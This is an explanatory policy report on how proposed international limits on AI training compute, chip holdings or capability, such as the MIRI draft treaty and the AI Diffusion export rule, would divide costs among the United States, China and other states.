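# Who bears the cost of international AI limits: how the choice of measure divides the burden among states

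## What would an international AI limit count, and what can it cost a state?

An international AI limit is a rule among states that restricts how capable AI systems may become, or how much computing hardware may go into them. As of December 2026, no binding limit exists, but several have been proposed. Each proposal has to pick something to count, because an inspector can't measure compliance with a bare promise not to build "dangerous AI". That choice largely determines which states give something up, since the hardware and the companies behind advanced AI are in very few countries.

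### Training, use and chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the calculation that adjusts them until the model does its job well. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and work through problems. Each addition or multiplication in this calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of these operations in a training run is its training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced at any given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

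NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed would need about 145 days to match Grok 4's training compute. Twice as many chips would need half the time. A ceiling on training compute therefore lets a state own any number of chips, as long as no single model is trained on too many of them for too long.

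The same chips can train a model and run the finished model for users, which is called inference. A limit on chips can therefore restrict a hospital's transcription service as well as the next frontier model, while a limit on training compute does not restrict the transcription service. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains that training is a fixed expense however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country.

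AI chips are expensive and hard to make. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a release price of $34,000 for the H100, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, each drawing about as much power as a microwave oven. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the special memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex of the machines that print them. Counting chips is appealing largely because there are few makers to monitor and the chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity.

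Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specifications on paper, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from them.

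### Four things a limit could count

The most direct candidate is training compute. States would agree to a single absolute cap on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) anyone may use to train a model. One draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, includes such a cap. Several governments already use compute thresholds in domestic law, though these trigger extra duties for a large training run rather than prohibiting it. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so a treaty would have to define which operations count.

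States could instead count chips. They might cap how many a state or company holds, or only keep a chip registry, which records who owns each chip and where it is, and is updated whenever chips are sold or moved. A count of chips does not show what they are computing.

Under an allowance system, the parties first agree on a formula, such as one based on population, that sets how much computing capacity each state receives. The unit can still be the H100-equivalent. Negotiators have to argue openly about each state's share, which they can avoid under an absolute cap because the division follows from where the cap is set.

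The last option is to limit capability, or what a model can do. Inspectors could test particular skills or use a statistic such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which expresses the same quantity in another form. Such a limit would not count hardware, and a developer that gets more from each chip would reach it on a smaller budget.

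### What a state can lose

The most discussed burden is the abilities a state must give up, meaning the systems its companies, laboratories and armed forces would have had without the limit. This loss should be measured against what the state would otherwise have done, which may be quite different from what it has today. A government with no plans to train a frontier model loses little, at least directly, when a treaty caps training.

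A strict cap on training could leave a mid-sized economy such as France or South Korea better or worse off. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state without its own frontier models must choose between "dependency", which exposes it to data theft, service cut-offs and poor terms of trade, and "weakness", which means adopting less AI and falling behind. They propose that such states pool their resources and build frontier models together. They project that the hardware for a leading cluster will rise in cost from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, more than most of these states could afford alone. A strict cap would forbid this joint project, but it would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead.

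Compliance is a different kind of cost. It includes keeping records, metering machines, answering inspectors' questions and paying lawyers. Part of this cost grows with the size of the industry, and the United States would pay the most. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers there, more than ten times the number in any other country. Another part is fixed, because a state needs a competent authority whether it has five relevant sites or five hundred, and a small state spreads that expense over much less hardware.

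A state can also lose secrecy, or control over its own facilities. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work on site alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, with physical access to hardware and research projects and the right to question employees. Such inspections put companies' trade secrets at risk and may expose a government's military or intelligence work on the same machines. Being far below the limit offers little protection, because inspectors can need as much access to confirm that a facility is below the limit as to catch one that is above it.

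A single rule can place these costs on different states. Suppose a treaty that names no country caps each state at 1 million H100-equivalents and requires every site with more than 1,000 to admit inspectors. Call its three parties Large, Middle and Small.

- Large has 5 million H100-equivalents and must switch off four-fifths of them.
- Middle has 800,000 and loses nothing on the day it signs. But if its capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it hits the ceiling in under three months.
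- Small has 20,000, all in one hall that its defense ministry shares with a university. It forgoes no computing power, and foreign inspectors now walk through the hall.

Such a rule is neutral in form, meaning its text treats all states alike, even if it affects them unequally. That alone does not make it unfair, since Large may also be the source of most of the danger.

### Where the chips and the developers are

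The real distribution is about as lopsided as the invented one. The newest national figures come from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan before being exported. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined.

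The American share is still growing. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also says that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. China's share would therefore be nearly twice as large under a treaty that counted chips as under one that counted H100-equivalents.

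Absolute numbers are less reliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, gives 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7, or about 1.4 million in total. For roughly the same period, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that about 15 million had been delivered worldwide, and Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. By these estimates, the blueprint's figures cover only 8 or 9% of the world's AI compute.

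The likely reason is that they come from a list of individual large clusters that researchers could identify. The website *US vs China*, which uses an earlier version of that list, estimates that the list covers 10–20% of global cluster performance. The shares are more reliable than the counts. In May 2025, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of listed cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, which is not far from the customs-based split.

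The absolute figure for China is much too low. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the gap. Epoch AI estimated its scale from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the resale market inside China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it puts the median at about a third of China's total. That implies roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China, eight to nine times the Oxford number, so a national ceiling based on the Oxford counts would be badly wrong.

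The best available total for 2026, about 44 million H100-equivalents worldwide, is inferred from a partial count. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest data centers, running or under construction in July 2026, amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives the world total. Multiplying Stanford HAI's 17.1 million by the 2.6-fold annual growth gives nearly the same figure. The dates do not match exactly, and most of Epoch AI's chip estimates have a twofold range of uncertainty, so the total is an order-of-magnitude estimate with some support. If the customs-based shares apply, the United States has about 32 million, China between 4 and 5 million, and everyone else about 8 million.

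Large sites are even scarcer outside the United States. China has three of the 60 largest. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has about 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

All these figures describe where chips are, not who owns or uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so location does not settle who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is to build a campus and operate it with several US companies. A limit by location would count the campus's chips against the United Arab Emirates, while a limit by owner or user might count many of them against the United States.

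Frontier developers are even more concentrated than chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI), all of which are American or belong to American companies. Poleg reports that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute in Epoch AI's model database, but notes that the database does not represent all national AI activity. The commentary *America First* argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, but that depends on how far behind the leader a model may be and still count as frontier.

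AI use is spread more widely than frontier development. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, and people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). A ceiling on frontier training would directly stop a handful of companies, while a tight limit on chips would affect people almost everywhere.

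### Where commitments stand

The current argument is about "pacing", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed, in one country or internationally. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for international pacing. AI Futures Project thinks it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them later, partly because slower American progress would also slow China. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace development alone.

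An international limit faces political obstacles. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, recounts that within a few days in September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, and President Xi offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI. The executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may be unachievable. AI Frontiers is more hopeful and argues that on-site inspection would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide.

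Official commitments do not set a numerical limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six American companies have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

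## Whom does a single ceiling on training compute bind?

A single ceiling on training compute binds the developers who already train above it. It also restricts states that have never trained a large model, because they could otherwise try to catch up by spending more on computation. The most detailed text for testing this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe.

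### What the draft forbids

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. People could go on using existing AI. New training would fall under these rules:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
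- Between 10^22 FLOP and those limits, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code and data for review, and wait for approval.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

Low-precision operations count in full, so a developer can't stay under the ceiling by switching to them. If the chips run 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, as the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Any larger cluster has to be in a monitored facility and listed in a chip register.

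Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so they limit training compute instead. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly less than the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, and they expect models trained at that scale with the algorithms of that time to be safe.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. In an emergency the head of that body can change the thresholds alone, but only for thirty days. Other states may join the council later, though MIRI's *Summary* describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers.

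### Who is over the line today

Public trackers tend to count models instead of developers. For instance, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts systems above 10^23 FLOP and assigns each to the country of its main organization. A count of developers has to start from individual models whose training compute has been published or estimated, so it gives only a minimum.

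| Training compute | Models above it | US developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50–100 in mid-2025 | At least 5 | At least 1 (DeepSeek) |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 in 2025 | At least 5 (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection AI, SpaceXAI) | None confirmed here; ByteDance is a candidate |
| 10^26 FLOP | No reliable count | At least 1 (SpaceXAI) | None confirmed here |

The model counts come from Scher and colleagues and from MIRI. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra among the models above 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 is far above that level. Anthropic belongs in that row because, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), it expects a 10^25 threshold to cover more of its models than a 10^26 threshold.

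The true numbers are surely higher. Epoch AI concentrated its search for models above 10^25 FLOP on seven developers with enough hardware for such runs, six of them American and the other ByteDance. Developers elsewhere may well have crossed 10^24 FLOP, but they can't account for much of the total, given the American and Chinese dominance that Poleg reports.

Grok 4, an American model, used about 500 times the training compute the draft would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the limit. Chinese developers have surely used more compute since 2025, but on these figures the ceiling would require American developers to cut back far more.

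The longer states wait to impose a ceiling, the more developers will have something to give up. Epoch AI warns that regulators who use a compute threshold must either cope with a growing number of models above it or keep raising it. A ban on training above the threshold would stop that growth once it took effect.

### Who loses a future option

The ceiling is low enough to block projects that even a state with no large models could easily afford. A thousand H100s, which would cost $34 million at the chip's release price, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Dozens of governments could pay for that. Far fewer could afford the multibillion-dollar cluster of a frontier project, so a ceiling set at the frontier would restrict most of those governments much less.

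The limit on older models also affects latecomers. A latecomer's cheapest way to get a strong national model is to download one whose developer has released the weights (the numbers learned in training) and train it further. Light adaptation, say to a local language, would usually stay under the 10^23 FLOP limit, but extensive further training would not.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That is true of new training, because American companies could no longer pull further ahead by using their extra hardware to build larger models than anyone else. But they could keep running the models they had already trained, including those far above 10^24 FLOP, and no other state could legally use as much compute to train an equal. The United States would therefore keep much of its existing lead, as long as nobody found a way to do more with 10^24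 FLOP.

### Why approval weighs more on third states

Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Either can refuse or demand changes. This requirement covers runs far below the ceiling. MIRI compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so such a lab would need both countries' consent for any run longer than about a week.

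An American developer faces one foreign inspector, while a Brazilian developer faces two. If each inspector refused one in ten foreign runs, independently of the other, and never refused a run from their own country, American and Chinese developers would get 90% of their runs approved, and everyone else 81%. If relations worsened and refusals rose to three in ten, approval rates would fall to 70% and 49%.

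The difference in bargaining power probably matters more. If the Chinese inspector blocks an American run without good reason, the American inspector can block a Chinese one, and both governments know it. Brazil has no inspector at anyone else's site. An American ally such as Japan would need China's consent for a medium-sized run even if Washington approved, and a government close to Beijing would likewise need American consent.

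Information also flows mostly one way. The developer gives the technical body access to its code and data, and the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, which limits leaks, but they can still remember what they read. A third state can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in either country, but the council must approve it. If the council's consensus rule applies as written, the suspected country could block the inspection.

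A small state has reasons to accept this. Requiring both powers' approval makes abuse harder, since neither can quietly grant its allies permission on its own. The council's members pay the regular budget, so other states owe no dues. People from every signatory work in the division that decides which research to restrict. The technical body can also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, subject to the council's veto.

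Scher and colleagues also expect some economic and military powers to join only if the agreement serves their interests. Such states could bargain for a council seat, but states with less leverage would have to accept the terms offered or stay out. Under the draft, states that join would receive benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refuse would face export controls and possible sanctions.

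### Four ways to write the limit

A common ceiling is one way to limit training, and the alternatives affect a leading state very differently. In a hypothetical example with three states, the largest training runs, in units of 10^24 FLOP, are 100 for Leader, 20 for Follower and 1 for Latecomer. Without a limit, Leader and Follower would scale up fivefold a year, and Latecomer, starting from a small base, tenfold. The table gives the largest new run each state could make after two years if it used everything the rule allowed.

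| Rule | Leader | Follower | Latecomer | Leader's multiple of Latecomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| No limit | 2,500 | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| Common ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| Equal cut of 90% | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Growth of at most double a year | 400 | 80 | 4 | 100 |

The freeze, the cut and the growth limit all preserve Leader's hundredfold advantage, which would have shrunk to 25-fold without an agreement. The equal cut is the most misleading of the three, because Leader appears to make nearly all the sacrifice but the ratio stays the same. Leader gives up 90 units and Latecomer less than one. The ratio is the better guide to who stays ahead, because a tenfold increase in compute tends to produce a roughly similar step in ability wherever a developer starts.

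Under the freeze, Leader keeps 4% and Latecomer 1% of the training scale each would have had after two years without a limit. Under the common ceiling, Leader keeps 0.4% and Latecomer 10%. A state that expects to grow fast should therefore prefer a ceiling, while a state that is already ahead should prefer most other limits.

The burden also depends on the level of the ceiling. A ceiling of 100 would not restrict Leader on the first day and would leave the others plenty of room to grow. At 1, neither Latecomer nor any other state could ever train anything larger than Latecomer does now, and the MIRI draft is close to this case. A growth limit can be easier on latecomers if it allows every state the same absolute increase. With 10 extra units a year, the three states would reach 120, 40 and 21 after two years, and Leader's level would be less than six times Latecomer's.

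Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents for numerical caps, including the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both states had large arsenals and larger tests to give up. The draft AI agreement is meant to include nearly every state, and most of them have never come close to its ceiling on training compute.

The ceiling row of the table also makes the states look more equal than they would be. A ceiling on each run doesn't limit how many runs a state makes. If Leader had a thousand times Latecomer's hardware, it could try a thousand variants in the time Latecomer needed for one, and learn from all of them. The MIRI draft restrains this by requiring approval and by restricting research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the total compute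 that a company uses to improve AI capabilities, which would cover those experiments. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and an inspector would have to judge what each computation was for.

### How better algorithms move the burden

A ceiling in FLOP stays fixed while the capability a developer can reach under it rises. Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so reaching a given capability takes less computation each year. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

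The draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. To keep a given ability out of reach of unmonitored clusters, this limit would have to fall as fast as the compute needed for that ability. After *t* years, the limit would be 16/3^t H100-equivalents if the compute requirement falls threefold each year, and 16/6^t if it falls sixfold.

| Years | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
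|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

The limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years at the slower, threefold rate, and after about 19 months at the faster, sixfold rate. MIRI says that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the rule would start to cover those computers after 3.5 to 4.6 years at the slower rate, or 2.2 to 2.8 years at the faster one.

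Some of that time has already passed. Scher and colleagues judged 16 H100-equivalents safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. If progress has continued at these rates, the equivalent figure in December 2026 is about 3.4 with threefold progress a year, or 1.3 with sixfold. Both rates are averages, and progress can be sudden. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2.

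As the rule covers smaller clusters, the burden spreads beyond the United States and China. A threshold of 10,000 chips affects a small number of large data centers, while a threshold of three or four affects university departments, hospitals and small companies in nearly every country, and their governments have to find the machines. Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult even with everyone's cooperation. They also think monitoring consumer computers would be wrong.

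The draft by Scher and colleagues aims to stop algorithms from improving by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover more efficient AI chips, ways of making them, and methods for spreading one training run across many sites. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think they are unavoidable here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work, which makes enforcement more plausible than it first sounds.

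The research limits also favor some states over others. Training methods that need less compute help states that are short of chips, and distributed training helps states whose chips are spread over several small sites. China would close its hardware gap through better chip-making. A ban on research in all three areas keeps the weaker party where it is, even if the ban also covers the leader's laboratories.

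Limits on algorithmic research would also protect the lead that finished models give their owners. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a 2025 run the size of Grok 4's after about 5.7 years. If it grew sixfold each year, this would take about 3.5 years. Latecomers could then catch up within the ceiling, but not if the research limits worked perfectly. These limits keep the ceiling meaningful, but they also do more than any other rule to preserve the leader's advantage.

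### What a ceiling means for developers with better methods

Developers also differ in method at any given time. Some evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. Drawing on that article, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. A worldwide ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of that year's Claude models, while Grok 4, from the year before, would have exceeded it fivefold.

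Suppose two developers both train at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and one needs only a third as much computation as the other for the same result. Its model will be as good as one the other would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Without the ceiling, the less efficient developer could make up the difference by buying three times as much computing time. The ceiling prevents this, so the developer with better methods keeps its advantage. That is hard on a state that has capital but few experienced researchers, because it can't buy a rival's trade secrets on the open market the way it can buy chips.

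It isn't obvious which of the two powers this favors. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it can't see their data. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the state of the art with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Chinese developers may do well under a tight ceiling. But developing training methods takes experiments, which need chips. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says compute remains an important basis for AI research.

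The same question arises in a dispute over American law. Anthropic wants safety rules to apply to large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because its efficient training keeps many of its models under the higher one. Both could be right, since a lower threshold covers both small companies and efficient ones. But Anthropic has trained frontier models with less than a tenth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP that Sacks attributes to leading models.

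The disclosure also bears on how easily a latecomer or a cheat could reach the frontier. On the draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, and at the release price they would cost $340 million. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data center of that size, but not one much smaller. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that how bad it is depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

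Nesov's point seems right for the MIRI draft, whose ceiling is a hundred times lower. Sixteen H100s would need two centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP. The prospects are worse for a ceiling near the frontier, because the final run costs little for a government and the main thing a latecomer lacks is the method.

The draft would also pressure developers to disclose secret methods. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list, which developers must be able to read in order to comply. A company with an unusually efficient technique would therefore have to reveal at least its outline to get it approved, or do without it in any run above that threshold.

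## What changes if allowances follow population, economic output or past use?

An allowance system, unlike a ceiling on training runs, limits how much hardware a state may own, and that limit depends heavily on the formula for dividing the world total. The United States would be allowed about 140 times as much hardware if shares followed present holdings as it would if all states got equal shares.

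### Four formulas

Call the world total *C*, in H100-equivalents. A state's allowance could be:

- Equal per state: *C* ÷ the number of states
- Per head: *C* × the state's population ÷ the world's population
- By output: *C* × the state's GDP ÷ the world's GDP
- By past use: *C* × the state's holdings on a base date ÷ the world's holdings on that date

The table divides 44 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock in December 2026. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, provides an independent check. It puts the world's stock at 20.2 million at the end of March 2026, and growth of 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year would bring that to 39 to 46 million by early December. The population and output shares are rounded United Nations and IMF figures for 2025, with output at market exchange rates. The past-use column uses Epoch AI's customs-based shares, and the number of states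 is 193, the UN's membership.

| State | Share of people | Share of output | Equal per state | Per head | By output | By past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 26% | 228,000 | 1.9 million | 11.4 million | 31.7 million |
| China | 17.2% | 17% | 228,000 | 7.6 million | 7.5 million | 4.4 million |
| India | 17.8% | 3.5% | 228,000 | 7.8 million | 1.5 million | No reliable figure |
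| United Arab Emirates | 0.14% | 0.5% | 228,000 | 61,000 | 220,000 | No reliable figure |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0.24% | 228,000 | 1.3 million | 110,000 | No reliable figure |

India, the Emirates and Nigeria share the remaining 18% of the stock, or 7.9 million H100-equivalents, with every other state except the two leaders. All the allowances rise and fall with the world total. If negotiators used the blueprint's count of about 1.44 million, which is far too low, the per-head rule would give the United States roughly 60,000 and India roughly 255,000.

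Under the per-head rule, the United States would have to give up 94% of its current computing power. It has one H100-equivalent for every 11 people, while China has one for every 320 and the rest of the world has one for about every 820. Under the output rule, the United States would still have to give up nearly two-thirds of it.

China would gain almost the same amount whether allowances followed population or output, so it has little reason to prefer one to the other. India would prefer population, which would give it five times as much as output would. The Emirates would prefer output. The European Union has even more at stake in that choice. Abecassis and colleagues put its share of the world's compute at 5%, which is close to its share of the world's population, but it produces about 18% of world output.

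An output rule also needs a definition of output. Adjusting for differences in price levels between countries lowers the American share to about 15% and raises China's to about 20% and India's to about 8%.

Equal allowances per state look absurd at the extremes. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, would be entitled to 19 H100-equivalents per inhabitant. But about four in five states have fewer people than the average of 43 million, so they would get more under this rule than under equal allowances per person. The rule could therefore pass if each state had one vote.

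### Whose past use, and on what date?

Past use is the hardest of the four to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The customs-based estimate for China is about 10%, and smuggling probably explains much of the gap. China would have to admit to having the smuggled chips to get an allowance for them, and the United States would hardly agree to reward purchases that broke its export controls.

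Chips that a company has bought may also sit in boxes for months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. A treaty that based allowances on running chips would penalize states where data centers wait longest for electricity.

The base date matters more here than it would in a slow-growing industry. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even at the lower rate of 2.6-fold, companies would have installed more than 60% of today's stock in the past twelve months. A base date one year ago would exclude all of those chips. If negotiators instead chose a future date, every government that could afford more chips would have a reason to buy them before then.

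Planned capacity wouldn't count, which would disadvantage states that started late but are building fast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 gigawatts of announced large sites in the Emirates and another 5 gigawatts across three sites in India. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so 5 gigawatts would support at least 4.5 million. That is less than India's per-head allowance but more than 70 times the Emirates' allowance.

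### What trading would change

Without trading, a per-head limit would be much tighter than its headline number. The United States could run only 1.9 million H100-equivalents. China and the rest of the world would have unused allowances, because they own only about 12 million between them. So at most 14 million of the world's 44 million could legally run on the first day, and the owners of the other 30 million would have to switch them off.

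If states could sell or lease unused allowances, American companies could keep their chips running by paying for allowances. If the allowance for one H100-equivalent leased for $1,000 a year, American users would owe about $30 billion a year, or 3% of the roughly $1 trillion that Epoch AI estimates companies worldwide are spending annually on AI chips and data centers. India would earn $7 billion a year if it used a tenth of its allowance and leased out the rest. The real price could be far higher, because demand for chips is growing quickly and the cap would not grow as fast.

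If states can trade allowances, the formula would decide which governments receive money, but the chips would go to whoever pays most for them, which for now mostly means American companies. The table does not separate these two outcomes. A poor state might reasonably prefer the money to chips it lacks the power stations to run. Leasing allowances would be safer than selling them, since a government short of cash could sell its allowance permanently just before it became valuable.

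Whether states should be able to trade allowances depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, so climate negotiators can let permits move freely. AI chips are different if the danger comes from one developer or one government getting very far ahead. A trade that moved ten million H100-equivalents to a single buyer would then defeat the purpose of the agreement, even though the world total stayed the same.

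### An equal quota per country: the AI Diffusion rule

The United States came close to imposing one of these formulas on most of the world. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule, an export control on advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. No other country had agreed to the rule, but foreign buyers had few alternatives because American companies design most of the world's AI chips.

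The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, would have had what *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) calls "near-frictionless access". BIS would normally have refused exports to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. All other countries, well over a hundred, would have formed a middle group with a quota.

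ArentFox Schiff's law-firm analysis, *The Parting Blow*, gives that quota as 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for 2025 to 2027. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each H100 counts as 15,832 units and the quota covered about 49,900 of them. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would refuse further licenses by default. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

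The quota did not depend on a country's size. India and Iceland were both in the middle group, so the same quota would have allowed India to import one H100 for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight.

The quota's burden fell mostly on domestic companies that wanted to own large clusters themselves. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips going to specially authorized data center operators did not count against the host country's quota. Only companies based in the United States or the allied group could get an authorization that covered many countries at once. Companies from the middle group could apply for one that was valid in a single country. An American cloud company with the broad authorization could have expanded in Warsaw without using Poland's quota, while a Polish company without an authorization could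 not.

Foreign governments objected mainly to the grouping. The allied group included ten members of the European Union and excluded seventeen, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. On the day BIS announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned that it restricted some member states, and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated international trade rules.

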